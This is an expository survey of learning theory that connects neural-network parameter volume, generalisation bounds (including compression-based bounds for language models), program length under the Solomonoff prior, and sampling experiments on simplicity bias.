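### How many guesses a fit takes

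Guess-and-check is another way to see this result. Each draw from the prior produces the target function with probability p, so the target turns up after 1/p draws on average. The target fits every error-free dataset, so the search stops there if it hasn't already found another function that fits. Because the draws don't depend on the data, the learner is in effect choosing from a list of about 1/p functions written down beforehand. With equal weights on that list, the main term of the Occam bound is ln(1/p).

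The length of the list is random, and allowing for this adds only a little. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that (ln 1/p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε examples are enough for a single random fitting network to have a test error below ε with confidence 1 − δ. For p = 2⁻²⁰⁰, 10,000 examples and 99 per cent confidence, the bound on the test error is 1.5 per cent. Running the search could take about 10⁶⁰ draws. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p, while the bound on the running time grows with 1/p.

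They also show that the share of the fitting volume occupied by poorly generalising settings shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With the same p and 10,000 examples, settings with a test error of 5 per cent or more make up less than 10⁻²⁵ of that volume, and the probability that this bound fails is equally small. This proves the volume hypothesis whenever the target has enough prior mass. Pakman and colleagues therefore treat the hypothesis as a consequence of a biased prior over functions.

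### Targets with enough weight

The remaining question is which targets have a large p. *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Berchenko, 2024) considers functions computed by random trees of AND and OR gates, whose inputs are variables or their negations. If there are v variables and the smallest tree for a target has g gates, a large random tree computes the target with probability at least about (8v)^(−g). This lower bound on the target's weight falls exponentially with the number of gates.

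Berchenko applies this to black-and-white images of 784 pixels. Ignoring constants, guess-and-check with a million labelled images should beat chance if the target needs at most on the order of 350,000 gates. With constants included, the argument guarantees 51 per cent accuracy for targets of up to about 77,000 gates, and 90 per cent for up to about 12,000. These circuits are large, but nobody knows whether circuits of that size can recognise ordinary images.

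Buzaglo and colleagues do the same for neural networks. They assume that a narrow teacher network produces the labels, and they draw each parameter of a wider student network uniformly from Q values, one of which is zero. Suppose both networks have one hidden layer and no biases. The student computes the teacher's function if some of its hidden units have the same weights as the teacher's units and the rest have an outgoing weight of zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then take any of the Q values.

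For example, take 100 inputs, a teacher with 10 hidden units, a student with 1,000, and four possible values per weight. The student has 101,000 weights, or 202,000 bits. Copying the teacher fixes 1,010 of the weights, and switching off the other 990 units fixes 990 more. That makes 2,000 weights, or 4,000 bits, so p is at least 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. About 56,000 examples then guarantee a test error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence, although the student has nearly twice as many weights as there are examples. Counting all the student's bits would require 2.8 million examples.

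In deeper networks, switching off a unit this way means setting its weights to every copied unit in the next layer to zero. If each unit also has a multiplier for its total input, as in standard techniques such as batch normalisation, setting that one multiplier to zero can switch the unit off. The guaranteed requirement then grows only in proportion to the student's width, plus the number of parameters in the teacher.

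Nobody knows how narrow a teacher for real data could be, so Buzaglo and colleagues work backwards from measured test errors. For ResNet50, an image classifier with a test error of about 25 per cent on the ImageNet photographs, the bound would match that error if there were a teacher with a twentieth as many channels in each layer, or about 159,000 parameters. For ResNet18, with an error of 30 per cent, the teacher could have about 241,000. They cannot check whether such teachers exist, since ordinary training might fail to find one that does. Their extension to continuous weights requires a minimum distance between the data and the teacher's decision boundaries. On generic data, this distance was so small that the bound was no better than the one for discrete weights.

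### When some labels are wrong

If some labels are wrong, the true function no longer fits the training data, and a network that does fit has to memorise the errors. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024) study networks with one-bit weights trained on labels that are each flipped with probability ε. Specifying which of n labels are flipped takes about n · H(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). They construct a network that stores the flips in little more than n · H(ε) weights and combine it with the teacher network.

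With 10,000 labels and 10 per cent noise, recording which labels were flipped takes about 4,700 bits. The Occam bound on test error is then about 33 per cent, leaving out the smaller number of bits needed to describe the teacher. More data doesn't lower this figure, because the number of flips grows in proportion to the number of examples. Using (1 − L)ⁿ in the proof instead of the looser e^(−nL) lowers the limit to 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), or 28 per cent. Harel and colleagues prove this same bound when the noise can depend on the input.

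If the noise is independent of the input, Harel and colleagues find the error itself. In large samples, a random fitting network disagrees with new noisy labels with probability close to 2ε(1 − ε). With 10 per cent noise, its error is about 18 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the teacher. This is the same error as if the network followed the teacher but independently flipped 10 per cent of its answers. The fitting network with the fewest weights has the same error in the limit. They call this tempered overfitting, because memorising the noise does some harm but doesn't reduce the predictions to chance.

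The theorem requires at least 16 layers, with widths that grow faster than n^(3/4), but the total number of units must stay small compared with n. Harel and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements might be impractical for real datasets.

### Infinitely wide networks

In Buzaglo and colleagues' bound, every unit added to the student increases the number of examples required, so the bound becomes useless as the width goes to infinity. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) avoids this by measuring the prior weight per unit. It studies networks whose output is an average over the units of the last hidden layer. The prior probability that such a network of width N comes within a given error of the target shrinks roughly as e^(−sN). The rate s, the target's reduced entropy, doesn't depend on the width.

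For a fixed depth and d binary inputs, they prove that three conditions on a family of targets are equivalent, with "polynomial" meaning at most some fixed power of d:

- A network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with small error.
- A Bayesian learner of polynomial width learns the target from a polynomial number of examples.
- An infinitely wide Bayesian learner does so too.

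Each of them holds exactly when the reduced entropy is polynomial.

One half of the proof compresses the infinite network into a small one. The data strongly affect the infinite network's units in only a few directions. Vaintrob and Hänni pick polynomially many units, keep their behaviour in those directions, and replace the rest with fresh random noise from the prior. They show that the output barely changes on any input. The small network belongs to a family, chosen before seeing the data, with a limited number of parameters, so its training error is close to its test error. The other half of the proof starts with a small network and replaces each unit with many slightly noisy copies. This gives a wide network that computes nearly the same function, and the prior probability of such copies is large enough to keep s polynomial.

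This is not true under another common infinite-width scaling, where a very wide network behaves like a fixed kernel method and cannot adapt its features to the data. Small networks can compute certain parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among chosen inputs is odd, but fixed kernel methods need more than polynomially many examples to learn them.

The theorem allows the number of examples to be any fixed power of d, the number of inputs. With 100 inputs, d¹⁰ is 10²⁰ examples. The theorem also applies only to a learner that samples from a posterior in which lower loss means higher probability. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that practical training methods find this posterior.

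### Bounds for large models

For a long time, bounds of this kind were vacuous for real networks, meaning that they allowed a higher error than random guessing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) recounts that in 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network with random weights on handwritten digits. Zhou and colleagues later obtained one for an ImageNet classifier by compressing it. The length of the compressed file determines the classifier's prior weight P(h).

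Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their log loss has no upper limit. Finzi and colleagues cap it by mixing a little of the uniform distribution into the predictions. Their inequality also allows each token to depend on the earlier ones. Apart from losses due to compression, the expected loss per token exceeds the training loss by at most

C ln V + (Σ + √2) √C,

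where C is essentially the length of the compressed model in nats divided by the number of training tokens, V is the number of possible tokens, and Σ measures how much the loss varies.

Finzi and colleagues worked out a typical case with 50,000 possible tokens, 20 training tokens per parameter and three bits per parameter. The training loss is about 2 nats and the bound adds about 1.8, for a total of about 3.8, compared with about 11 for uniform guessing. The model is therefore as uncertain on its training text as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens, and the bound guarantees that the equivalent number on new text is at most about 45. They then evaluated the bound on the Pythia language models, compressed to four bits per parameter, and found that it improved with model size. They left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly.

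Rounding each parameter separately always gives a file that grows with the number of parameters. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding the training process. A student model generates batches of text, and a teacher model, trained on real data, selects one by a rule that makes it a random sample from the teacher's distribution. The student trains on that batch, and the code records only which batch the teacher selected. This takes few bits when the two models have similar distributions. Anyone with the recorded choices and the same random numbers can rebuild the student without the teacher. As in bits-back coding, the code doesn't use bits to specify which of many equally good samples the student trained on.

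The result is close to one bit per parameter for language models with 20 training tokens per parameter. In Finzi and colleagues' formula, going from four bits to one reduces the sum of the two largest terms, C ln V and √(2C), from about 2.0 nats to about 0.6. For models of up to billions of parameters, Qiu and colleagues report tighter bounds than four-bit rounding would give even if rounding didn't make the model worse. The number of bits per parameter falls as models grow, so the upper bound on the gap between training and test loss shrinks. At equal loss, larger models have shorter total codes.

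These guarantees apply to the student, not the original model, just as bounds based on rounding apply only to the rounded model. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code's length without producing the code, because encoding time grows exponentially with the disagreement between teacher and student.

Other approaches give weaker results. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a model uses instead of measuring prior weight. With 200,000 samples, it bounds the loss of the small version of GPT-2 at 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60, compared with 17.97 for guessing. With 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound is no better than guessing.

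The prior matters just as much when a researcher searches for a good prompt and keeps the model's parameters fixed. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that an uninformative prior can leave the bound vacuous on small samples, whereas a prior that reflects the structure of the data can tighten it. Suppose a 20-token prompt makes no errors on 1,000 examples. If all sequences from a vocabulary of 50,000 have equal weight, the Occam bound on test error is 22 per cent. If the prior is a language model that gives each token a probability of 1/50, the bound is 8 per cent.

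The prior weights in the language-model bounds come from compression methods that researchers designed, not from parameter volume under random initialisation. The bounds show that SGD finds networks with short descriptions in those codes, but not why it finds them or that they occupy a large share of parameter space. Finzi and colleagues likewise say that their argument from training curves gives evidence that a model contains little information but doesn't explain why.

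## Proofs that link parameter volume to program length

The bounds on test error work with any prior weights, so they don't show how a network's volumes compare with the weights that Solomonoff's prior gives to programs. A short proof shows that a function with a large volume must have a short program, after allowing for the bits that describe the architecture. The converse fails in some architectures, where functions with short programs have little or no volume, and nobody has proved it for the networks in common use.

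### Naming a function by its place in a list

Suppose a sender and a receiver share a network architecture and a long list of parameter settings drawn at random from the prior. To send a function, the sender transmits the position of the first setting on the list that produces it. A function with volume V first appears after 1/V draws on average, so writing down its position takes about log₂(1/V) bits, plus a few to mark where the number ends.

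In the four-bit model, the function 0, 1, 1 has a volume of 1/16. It first appears on the 16th draw on average, so its position takes about four bits to write down. A function with a volume of 2⁻³⁰ takes about a billion draws to find, and its position takes about 30 bits, even if a single setting has 10,000 eight-bit weights and would take 80,000 bits to write out. The chance that the first match comes more than ten times later than average is below 1 in 20,000, and a position ten times as large takes only 3.3 more bits.

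A program has no access to a shared random list, but it can do without one if the parameters have finitely many possible values and the functions are finite tables. It goes through every setting, adds up the volume of each function, and assigns codewords by the construction behind Kraft's inequality. This gives

K(f) ≤ log₂(1/P(f)) + c,

where c is the number of bits that describe the architecture, the prior and the decoding procedure. Equivalently, P(f) is at most 2^(c − K(f)). If c is 10,000 bits, a function with a K of a million bits has a volume of at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰. No architecture with a short description can give a large volume to a very complex function.

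The inequality still holds when the altered four-bit model is enlarged to a table of a million entries, even though a patternless table then takes up half the volume. The architecture has that table built in, so c is at least about a million bits. The inequality is useless for tables of 128 output bits, because c includes the code for the network and its prior, which may easily take thousands of bits. Any simplicity bias among such tables needs another explanation.

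The program that adds up volumes could run for longer than the age of the universe, but K does not count running time. Dominance gives a similar result without the search. If c′ bits of code simulate the network and read its parameters from the random bits that follow, the function's total weight among programs is at least 2^(−c′) · V, and each of these programs runs about as fast as a simulated network. Bushnaq expects, but has not proved, that something like this holds for programs with limited memory and running time. If so, a learner that averages over such programs should predict about as well as the volume of a good network guarantees, with extra loss of at most the length of the architecture's description.

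### A bound for inputs from any source

Bushnaq also puts volume in the place of program length in the regret bound for Solomonoff induction. The learner starts with a uniform prior over a bounded region of parameter space and averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior. Choose any setting w\* and any tolerance ε. Let V(w\*, ε) be the share of the prior whose settings give each label, on every possible input, a log probability within ε bits of the one that w\* gives. After N examples,

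learner's expected total loss ≤ expected total loss of w\* + log₂(1/V(w\*, ε)) + Nε.

The proof is the same as for mixtures. We keep only the settings that match w\* and drop the others from the average. Each remaining setting needs at most ε more bits per example than w\*, and dropping the others adds at most log₂(1/V) bits in total.

We can choose the tolerance after the fact. Suppose V is 2⁻³⁰⁰ at a tolerance of 0.001. For 10,000 examples, the learner's extra loss is at most 300 + 10 = 310 bits. For a million examples, the same tolerance gives 300 + 1,000 = 1,300 bits, so a smaller tolerance may be better. If each halving of the tolerance adds 25 bits to the first term, a tolerance of 0.0001 gives 383 + 100 = 483 bits. Those 25 bits per halving would correspond to the learning coefficient λ. Bushnaq leaves open whether the volume shrinks at this steady rate in practical networks, and whether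 the sampling methods that estimate λ could measure it.

Unlike Watanabe's formulas, this bound does not require examples to be independent or to come from a fixed distribution. It therefore has to compare settings on all inputs rather than by their average loss. For example, two settings might agree on every outdoor photograph but disagree on indoor ones, so they are not interchangeable if indoor photographs can arrive later.

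For example, suppose the settings that match w\* on outdoor photographs have a volume of 2⁻²⁰⁰, and only one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these also matches it on indoor photographs. Ignoring the tolerance, the extra loss is at most 200 bits on outdoor photographs alone and at most 300 bits on both kinds, in any order. The additional 100 bits come from having to distinguish between solutions that match w\* on outdoor photographs but can differ on indoor ones.

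The bound can depend heavily on which inputs count as "all inputs". For example, a model might have one weight w and one numerical input x, with the log odds of the label 1 equal to w times x. The prior on w is uniform from −1 to 1 and the tolerance is 0.01 bits. Specifying a weight away from the edges of the prior then takes at most 10.5 bits if x stays between −10 and 10, and at most 17.1 bits if x stays between −1,000 and 1,000. If x can be any number, no other weight matches w\* on every input, so the volume is zero and the bound is infinite. Bushnaq suggests excluding inputs that the learner will never meet, such as images above a certain brightness.

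The post also includes a guess that matching on all inputs tends to take fewer bits than the corresponding condition in singular learning theory. This looks like a slip, because if w\* gives the true distribution, every setting that matches it on all inputs also has a low average loss. The stricter condition can therefore only leave less volume and require more bits.

### The learning coefficient in a bound on M

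Troiani and Murfet connect λ to the Solomonoff prior M itself. M is a sum over programs, whereas the marginal likelihood is an integral over continuous parameters. They join the two with a program that draws a parameter setting at random but works out its digits only as it needs them:

1. Start with the whole parameter space as the current cell.
2. Before printing item t of the data, cut the cell into smaller cells and pick one at random, with probability proportional to its prior mass. Repeat until the log probability of any item varies by at most 1/t² within the cell.
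3. Print item t by sampling from the model at the centre of the cell, then go back to step 2 for the next item.

In their example, two parameters, w₁ and w₂, each lie between 0 and 1, so their possible values form a square. The probability of printing a 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The program prints the first bit using the values at the centre of the square, which give a 1 with probability 5/16. Before the second bit, it divides the square into quarters and picks one. It repeats this step twice within the chosen quarter before the third bit, which leaves a cell with 1/64 of the square's area. That cell is small enough that the program doesn't need to divide it again for the fourth bit.

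Using the centre of a cell instead of an exact setting introduces an error at every step, but the errors shrink fast enough that their total is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, or about 1.64. The program therefore prints any sequence, however long, with a probability between about one fifth and five times its marginal likelihood, a difference of at most 2.4 bits.

The same program must work for data of every length. If the cells have a fixed size, the error could grow in proportion to the length of the data. A program given the number of items n could set the right cell size at the start, but stating n usually takes about log₂ n bits, which is as large as the term the theorem is meant to capture.

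The program has a fixed length, so dominance applies to it: M gives every sequence at least a constant fraction of the marginal likelihood. If Watanabe's conditions also hold, his free energy formula gives

−log M(data) ≤ n Lₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability.

Here Lₙ(w₀) is again the average loss of the best setting on the data, and m is the multiplicity. The construction also requires that a program can calculate the model's probabilities, that no item's probability falls below some positive minimum, and that the model changes at a limited rate as the parameters move. Troiani and Murfet developed the construction from the two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues. That code has an excess length of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n when the model contains the true distribution.

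This is only an upper bound. M also includes every other program, and some may do much better. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability exactly 1/3. For a coin of unknown bias, λ is 1/2, so the penalty λ log n is 10 bits after a million tosses and 20 bits after a trillion. But another program has 1/3 written into its code. If this makes it 30 bits longer than the program for an unknown bias, it gives the better bound from about 10¹⁸ tosses onwards, because its penalty never grows. The same holds for any true distribution that a program can compute, so for such data the λ log n term eventually overstates M's loss.

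A larger λ therefore does not mean that M gives a function less weight. In the one-parameter model with the functions x⁴ and 1, λ is 1/4 for x⁴ and 1/2 for the constant. The bound is lower for data from x⁴, but both functions have very short programs.

### Short programs with little volume

Bushnaq's post also conjectures a bound in the opposite direction. The loss of a learner that averages over networks would be at most the loss of any program within fixed limits of memory and time, plus the program's length and the number of bits needed to set up the machine inside the network. A function with a K-bit program would then have a parameter volume of at least about 2^(−K), apart from a constant factor and the tolerance. If both conjectures held, replacing programs with networks would matter little more than switching from one programming language to another.

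Bushnaq expects this one to be false in general, and polynomials show how it can fail. The rule that labels odd numbers 1 and even numbers 0 has a very short program. But a polynomial that is positive at the odd numbers from 1 to 1,000 and negative at the even ones must cross zero at least 999 times, so its degree must be at least 999. The rule therefore has no volume in the family of polynomials of degree 20.

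Architectures that can simulate a general-purpose computer, such as recurrent networks and transformers that write out intermediate steps, avoid this problem. Bushnaq at first thought the ability to simulate a computer would be enough for a proof, but could not complete one for transformers because of the parameters the program doesn't use.

On a universal machine, a short program leaves the rest of the tape free because the machine never reads it. In a network, every weight multiplies whatever signal reaches it at every step, so a random value in an unused part of the network can disturb the simulated computation. We can prevent this by fixing other parameters to switch off the unused part, but those parameters are then no longer free. In Buzaglo and colleagues' proof, some parameters must be fixed in this way for every spare unit in the student network.

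Bushnaq's attempts produced a factor above 1 in front of the program length. A factor of 2 can already change which solution has the larger guaranteed volume. Suppose a 100-bit program reproduces 150 random-looking labels, and the network could instead store them in a table at one bit per label. With a factor of 1, the program has 2⁵⁰ times as much volume as the table. With a factor of 2, the program's guaranteed volume is only 2⁻²⁰⁰, which is 2⁵⁰ times smaller than the table's. The program's true volume could be larger, but the proof would no longer show that it exceeds the table's.

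Running time is a separate obstacle to linking volume to program length. Suppose a function takes a 30-bit number, applies a short scrambling rule to it a trillion times and outputs the last bit. Its program might be 300 bits long, which would give it a weight of about 2⁻³⁰⁰ in the Solomonoff prior. An ordinary network performs the same limited number of operations on every input. If the scrambling has no shortcut, a network that performs far fewer than a trillion operations cannot carry out the steps and would have to store the answers for all 2³⁰ inputs, about a billion bits. The function's volume would then presumably be close to that of a patternless table. The size of the smallest circuit that computes the function is therefore a more natural measure of complexity for such a network than K.

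### Turing machines with noisy codes

In one kind of model, unused code can take any value without changing what the program does. *Geometry of Program Synthesis* (Clift, Murfet and Wallbridge, 2021) turns the codes of Turing machines into a continuous parameter space. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. For each combination of current state and symbol, its code has an entry that specifies the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. The paper replaces each of these choices with a probability distribution, and the simulator draws from it each time it reads the entry. An ordinary program is a point in this space where every distribution gives one option probability 1.

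With ten states and two symbols, the code has 20 entries of 12 parameters each, for 240 in total. A program that uses only two of the states reads at most four entries, so the 192 parameters in the other 16 can take any values without changing the output. These free directions lower λ. Clift and colleagues use this to relate λ to a version of Kolmogorov complexity that counts states and symbols, so a function that a small machine can compute has a small λ. The proof works because a Turing machine doesn't read the entries it doesn't need, which is the property Bushnaq could not reproduce in a transformer.

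But λ can also fall for reasons unrelated to length. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) studies what happens when the simulator misreads an entry of the program. If each single misreading affects the output differently, the loss rises in every direction away from the program. If the program can correct errors as it runs, small changes to its code raise the loss less, and λ can be lower.

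Suppose a program depends on one entry, which the simulator misreads with probability w. If the simulator reads the entry once, it gives a wrong output with probability w, and the loss grows like w². If it reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, it gives a wrong output with probability about 3w², and the loss grows like w⁴. By the rules for single parameters, the entry's contribution to λ falls from 1/2 to 1/4. If the loss is the square of the error probability and we allow a loss of 0.0001, w can be as large as 0.01 without the vote and 0.058 with it.

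The voting program is longer, and the entries that carry out the vote add parameters of their own, so the vote lowers λ overall only if it protects enough of the code. The example still shows why a small λ and a short program are different properties. Murfet and Troiani point out that two programs that compute the same function can have different geometry around them, so a posterior over parameters can give one more weight than the other even though they make the same predictions. K depends only on the length of the shorter program.

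### The smallest weights that hold a program

Another way to relate networks to programs is to ask how small the weights can be in a network that computes a given function. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studies looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly and gain one position of working memory each time, so they can run for as long as a program needs. Each weight is a whole-number multiple of a fixed step δ, up to some maximum size.

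Musat raises the absolute value of each weight to a power p, at least 1, and adds up the results. The power 2 corresponds to ordinary weight decay. In units of δᵖ, every nonzero weight adds at least 1 to this total. The theorem states that the smallest total for a function f is asymptotically

K(f) / log₂ K(f),

meaning that the ratio of the two tends to 1 as K(f) grows.

The logarithm appears because most of the bits needed to describe a weight specify its position. If we remove every unit with no nonzero incoming weight from a network with k nonzero weights, at most about k units remain. Specifying a nonzero weight's position therefore takes about log₂ k bits, and its value takes only a few more. A program of about k log₂ k bits can then describe and simulate the whole network, so K(f) is at most about k log₂ k, and k is at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

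The other half of the proof requires a network that stores a program this compactly. Musat encodes the program's bits in the pattern of ones and zeros in a large, sparse matrix, and adds a small circuit that reads the entries one by one. Another part of the network, whose size doesn't depend on the program, is a universal machine that runs the program. Almost all the nonzero weights are in the matrix, and with the right dimensions their number approaches K/log₂ K.

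The number of ones approaches K/log₂ K very slowly as programs get longer. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂ K is about 50,000, but Musat's formula puts about 375,000 ones in the matrix. For a trillion bits, the construction still uses about twice the limiting number. Better choices of matrix would reduce these figures, but the theorem is about very long programs, so it doesn't show which of two functions with short programs needs smaller weights.

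The MAP estimate under the universal prior is the function that minimises the total code length, which is K plus the number of bits that encode the data given the function. Suppose we instead minimise the data bits plus a penalty on the weights, where each smallest nonzero weight adds log₂ of the best achievable total code length. If that length is a million bits, each such weight adds about 20 bits. Musat uses the theorem to prove that, as the tasks become more complex, the ratio of the resulting function's total code length to the optimum tends to 1.

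This guarantee is weaker than those for Solomonoff induction, where the extra loss stays below a constant. A ratio of 1.01 on a billion bits is an excess of ten million bits. The right penalty also depends on the optimal code length, which nobody can compute, so in practice someone would have to find the penalty by trial and error. The proof concerns the best possible setting of the weights and does not show that any training method reaches it.

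### Why the priors do not match

Musat shows that random networks do not resemble random programs, even though the best solutions under the two criteria correspond. Musat assumes that each weight is drawn independently from the same distribution over the allowed values, and that the network grows without bound while the expected number of nonzero weights tends to a limit, which may be infinite.

If the limit is finite, almost all of these networks never output anything, because their few nonzero weights are scattered across an enormous network and almost never connect. A working network needs a chain of connections from its input to its output. As a rough illustration, if 100 nonzero weights are placed at random in a million-by-million matrix of connections between units, the chance that any of them leads into another is only about 1 per cent. If the limit is infinite, the networks have plenty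 of connections, but the probability that the weights stay below any fixed total size tends to zero, so the small networks that correspond to short programs almost never occur.

A prior that explicitly favours small weights doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a function's prior probability halves with each unit added to its smallest total. A function with a K of a million bits has a total of about 50,000, so its probability would be about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. There are more than 2⁹⁹⁹⁰⁰⁰ functions of about this complexity, so their probabilities would add up to far more than 1, and the sum would grow without limit as K grows. A faster rate of decay only moves the problem to larger K, because K/log₂ K falls ever further behind K.

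The infinite case resembles ordinary initialisation, where nearly every weight is nonzero. In this case, Musat's theorem excludes small weights but not simple functions, since a network full of nonzero weights may still compute a simple function. Musat leaves open whether such a prior gives sensible weights to programs. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Bushnaq's second conjecture, but it does show that the conjecture doesn't follow just from replacing the smallest network for each function with the volume of all the networks that compute it. For networks without loops, the evidence comes mostly from experiments that draw parameters at random.

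### Circuit size for networks without loops

Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proves a counterpart for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Jacot measures a function's simplicity by the number of AND, OR and NOT gates in the smallest circuit that approximates it to within an error ε. This measure suits a network that performs a fixed amount of computation. Circuit size agrees with K on many tasks, but differs when a function's running time is much greater than its description length, as with the trillion rounds of scrambling.

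Jacot considers functions for which halving the error multiplies the circuit size by more than four. A circuit can approximate the average of many such functions by computing a random sample of them, and halving the sampling error takes a sample four times as large. Because the circuits for the individual functions grow faster than that, a careful mix of rough and precise approximations keeps the circuit size for the average within a constant factor of that of the individual functions. The set of functions below a given complexity is therefore convex, up to a constant, meaning that blends of its members nearly belong to it. This is encouraging for methods like gradient descent, which make small continuous changes and have no obvious way to search among separate circuits.

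For networks, Jacot defines a complexity R, which is roughly the sum of the sizes of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. If R is small, we can prune the network to about R²/ε² randomly chosen connections, suitably rescaled, and change its outputs by only about ε. A circuit of size about R²/ε² can then compute the pruned network's outputs. Conversely, a family of small circuits for a function yields a network with a small R if the function is also reasonably smooth.

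Minimising R guarantees a circuit whose size is at most about the square of the smallest possible size. If 10,000 gates would do, the guarantee allows 100 million. Jacot suggests that this gap between the guaranteed and smallest sizes may arise only for functions whose intermediate steps are very irregular, and shows that it is much smaller for functions built up from smooth parts. The need for smoothness distinguishes R from circuit size, since a small circuit can compute a sudden jump from 0 to 1, which is hard for a network with a small R.

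Jacot's theorem, like Musat's, compares the best network with the best circuit and does not involve volume. Vaintrob and Hänni's equivalence does involve volume, but it ties learning to network size instead of program length and holds only up to an arbitrary fixed power.

### Choosing a prior to fit programs

Researchers can design a prior over weights that matches program length if the usual ones don't. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) construct a transformer whose main weights act as an interpreter for a program stored in a series of adjustable vectors placed before the input. They choose a prior under which a program of z bits takes z bits plus a constant to describe, and prove that the shortest total code for the data approaches the optimum over all programs as the transformer's depth and working memory grow.

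The version for gradient-based training learns a probability distribution for each weight and uses bits-back coding to measure the description length. Vectors beyond the end of the program have no effect on the output, so they can keep their prior distribution and add nothing to this length. The training objective therefore includes an explicit term for free parameters.

The description length depends heavily on the details of the code. If the vectors are rounded, the program area is cut to the right length and every layer has the same weights, the description takes z bits plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the memory. Without any of these, its length grows in proportion to the number of parameters, however short the program. If the program sits in the ordinary layer weights instead of the added vectors, Shaw and colleagues' best bound grows with z², which is on the order of a million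 bits for a 1,000-bit program. Musat's construction also stores its program in a large matrix, but it avoids this quadratic growth because only the nonzero entries count toward the description length.

Shaw and colleagues tested the objective on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They built one transformer by compiling a simple program into its weights and trained others from random starting weights.

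| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on unfamiliar lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the data only | not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled program | Total description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled solution scores much better on the objective, and its weights take about 3,000 times fewer bits than those of the network trained from random weights. It is also the only solution that works on strings of unfamiliar lengths. But training from random weights did not come close to it, even though that training minimised the same objective.

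Shaw and colleagues found the same failure in a two-layer network that only had to copy its input. The prior, which training also adjusts, collapsed into a single broad peak. The prior in the hand-built solution has several narrow peaks, so most weights take one of a few standard values and need very few bits to describe.

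## Experiments that draw networks at random

The constants in the proofs are too large to show which functions of seven binary inputs take up the most parameter volume in an ordinary network, so researchers estimate the volumes by sampling. They draw a parameter setting from the prior, run the network on all 128 inputs, record the outputs, and repeat millions of times. The fraction of draws that produce a function is an estimate of its volume.

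Counting works only if some functions turn up repeatedly. If all 2¹²⁸ functions had equal volume, the chance of seeing any of them twice in ten billion draws would be less than one in 10¹⁸. In practice, randomly drawn networks very often compute the same functions. But a function with a volume of 10⁻²⁰ will almost certainly not appear in that many draws, so the counts cover only the functions with the most volume.

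### A stand-in for K

Since K is uncomputable, most of these experiments score functions by how well their lists of outputs compress. They usually use a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976, which reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, each the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, average the word counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiply by log₂ of the string's length. A string of only zeros or only ones gets log₂ of its length.

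For example, the method cuts 0001101001000101 into 0, 001, 10, 100, 1000 and 101. The reversed string also has six words, and log₂ 16 is 4, so the score is 6 × 4 = 24. The alternating string 0101010101010101 has only three words (0, 1 and the rest) because everything after the first two bits repeats what came before, so its score is 12. These scores rank strings by regularity but are not program lengths in bits, since a 16-bit string can score 24.

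The method finds repetition but misses other kinds of pattern, and Dingle and colleagues give the digits of π as an example. The same problem affects the tables in these experiments. If we list the inputs in numerical order, a function that copies its last input has a score of 21. The parity of all seven inputs has a score of 91, although a program for it is hardly longer. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) warns that such outputs can look like exceptions to a simplicity bias, because they have a high probability and a high measured complexity even though they are simple.

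### An upper bound on probability

Dingle and colleagues did not start from neural networks. They considered any fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, and asked how often a random input produces a given output x. Their proof assigns short codewords to probable outputs, like the proof that a function with a large volume has a short program. They then replace K with the approximate complexity K̃ and assume that the bound keeps its form:

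P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b) approximately,

where a and b depend on the rule but not on x. They estimate a without any sampling, by requiring the bound to fall to the average probability at the highest complexity. This makes a equal to log₂ of the number of outputs, divided by the largest value of K̃.

The bound requires a nonlinear rule with a short description, many outputs, and far more inputs than outputs. The rule must also not produce large numbers of pseudorandom outputs, because the compressor would estimate their complexity wrongly.

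One test uses RNA, a chain molecule that folds into a shape determined by its sequence. There are about 10³³ sequences of 55 units but only about 10¹³ shapes, and half of the sequences fold into fewer than 0.1 per cent of the shapes. The predicted bound was close to the highest probabilities at each complexity. It also worked for models of the daily rhythm of cells, financial trading and plant growth.

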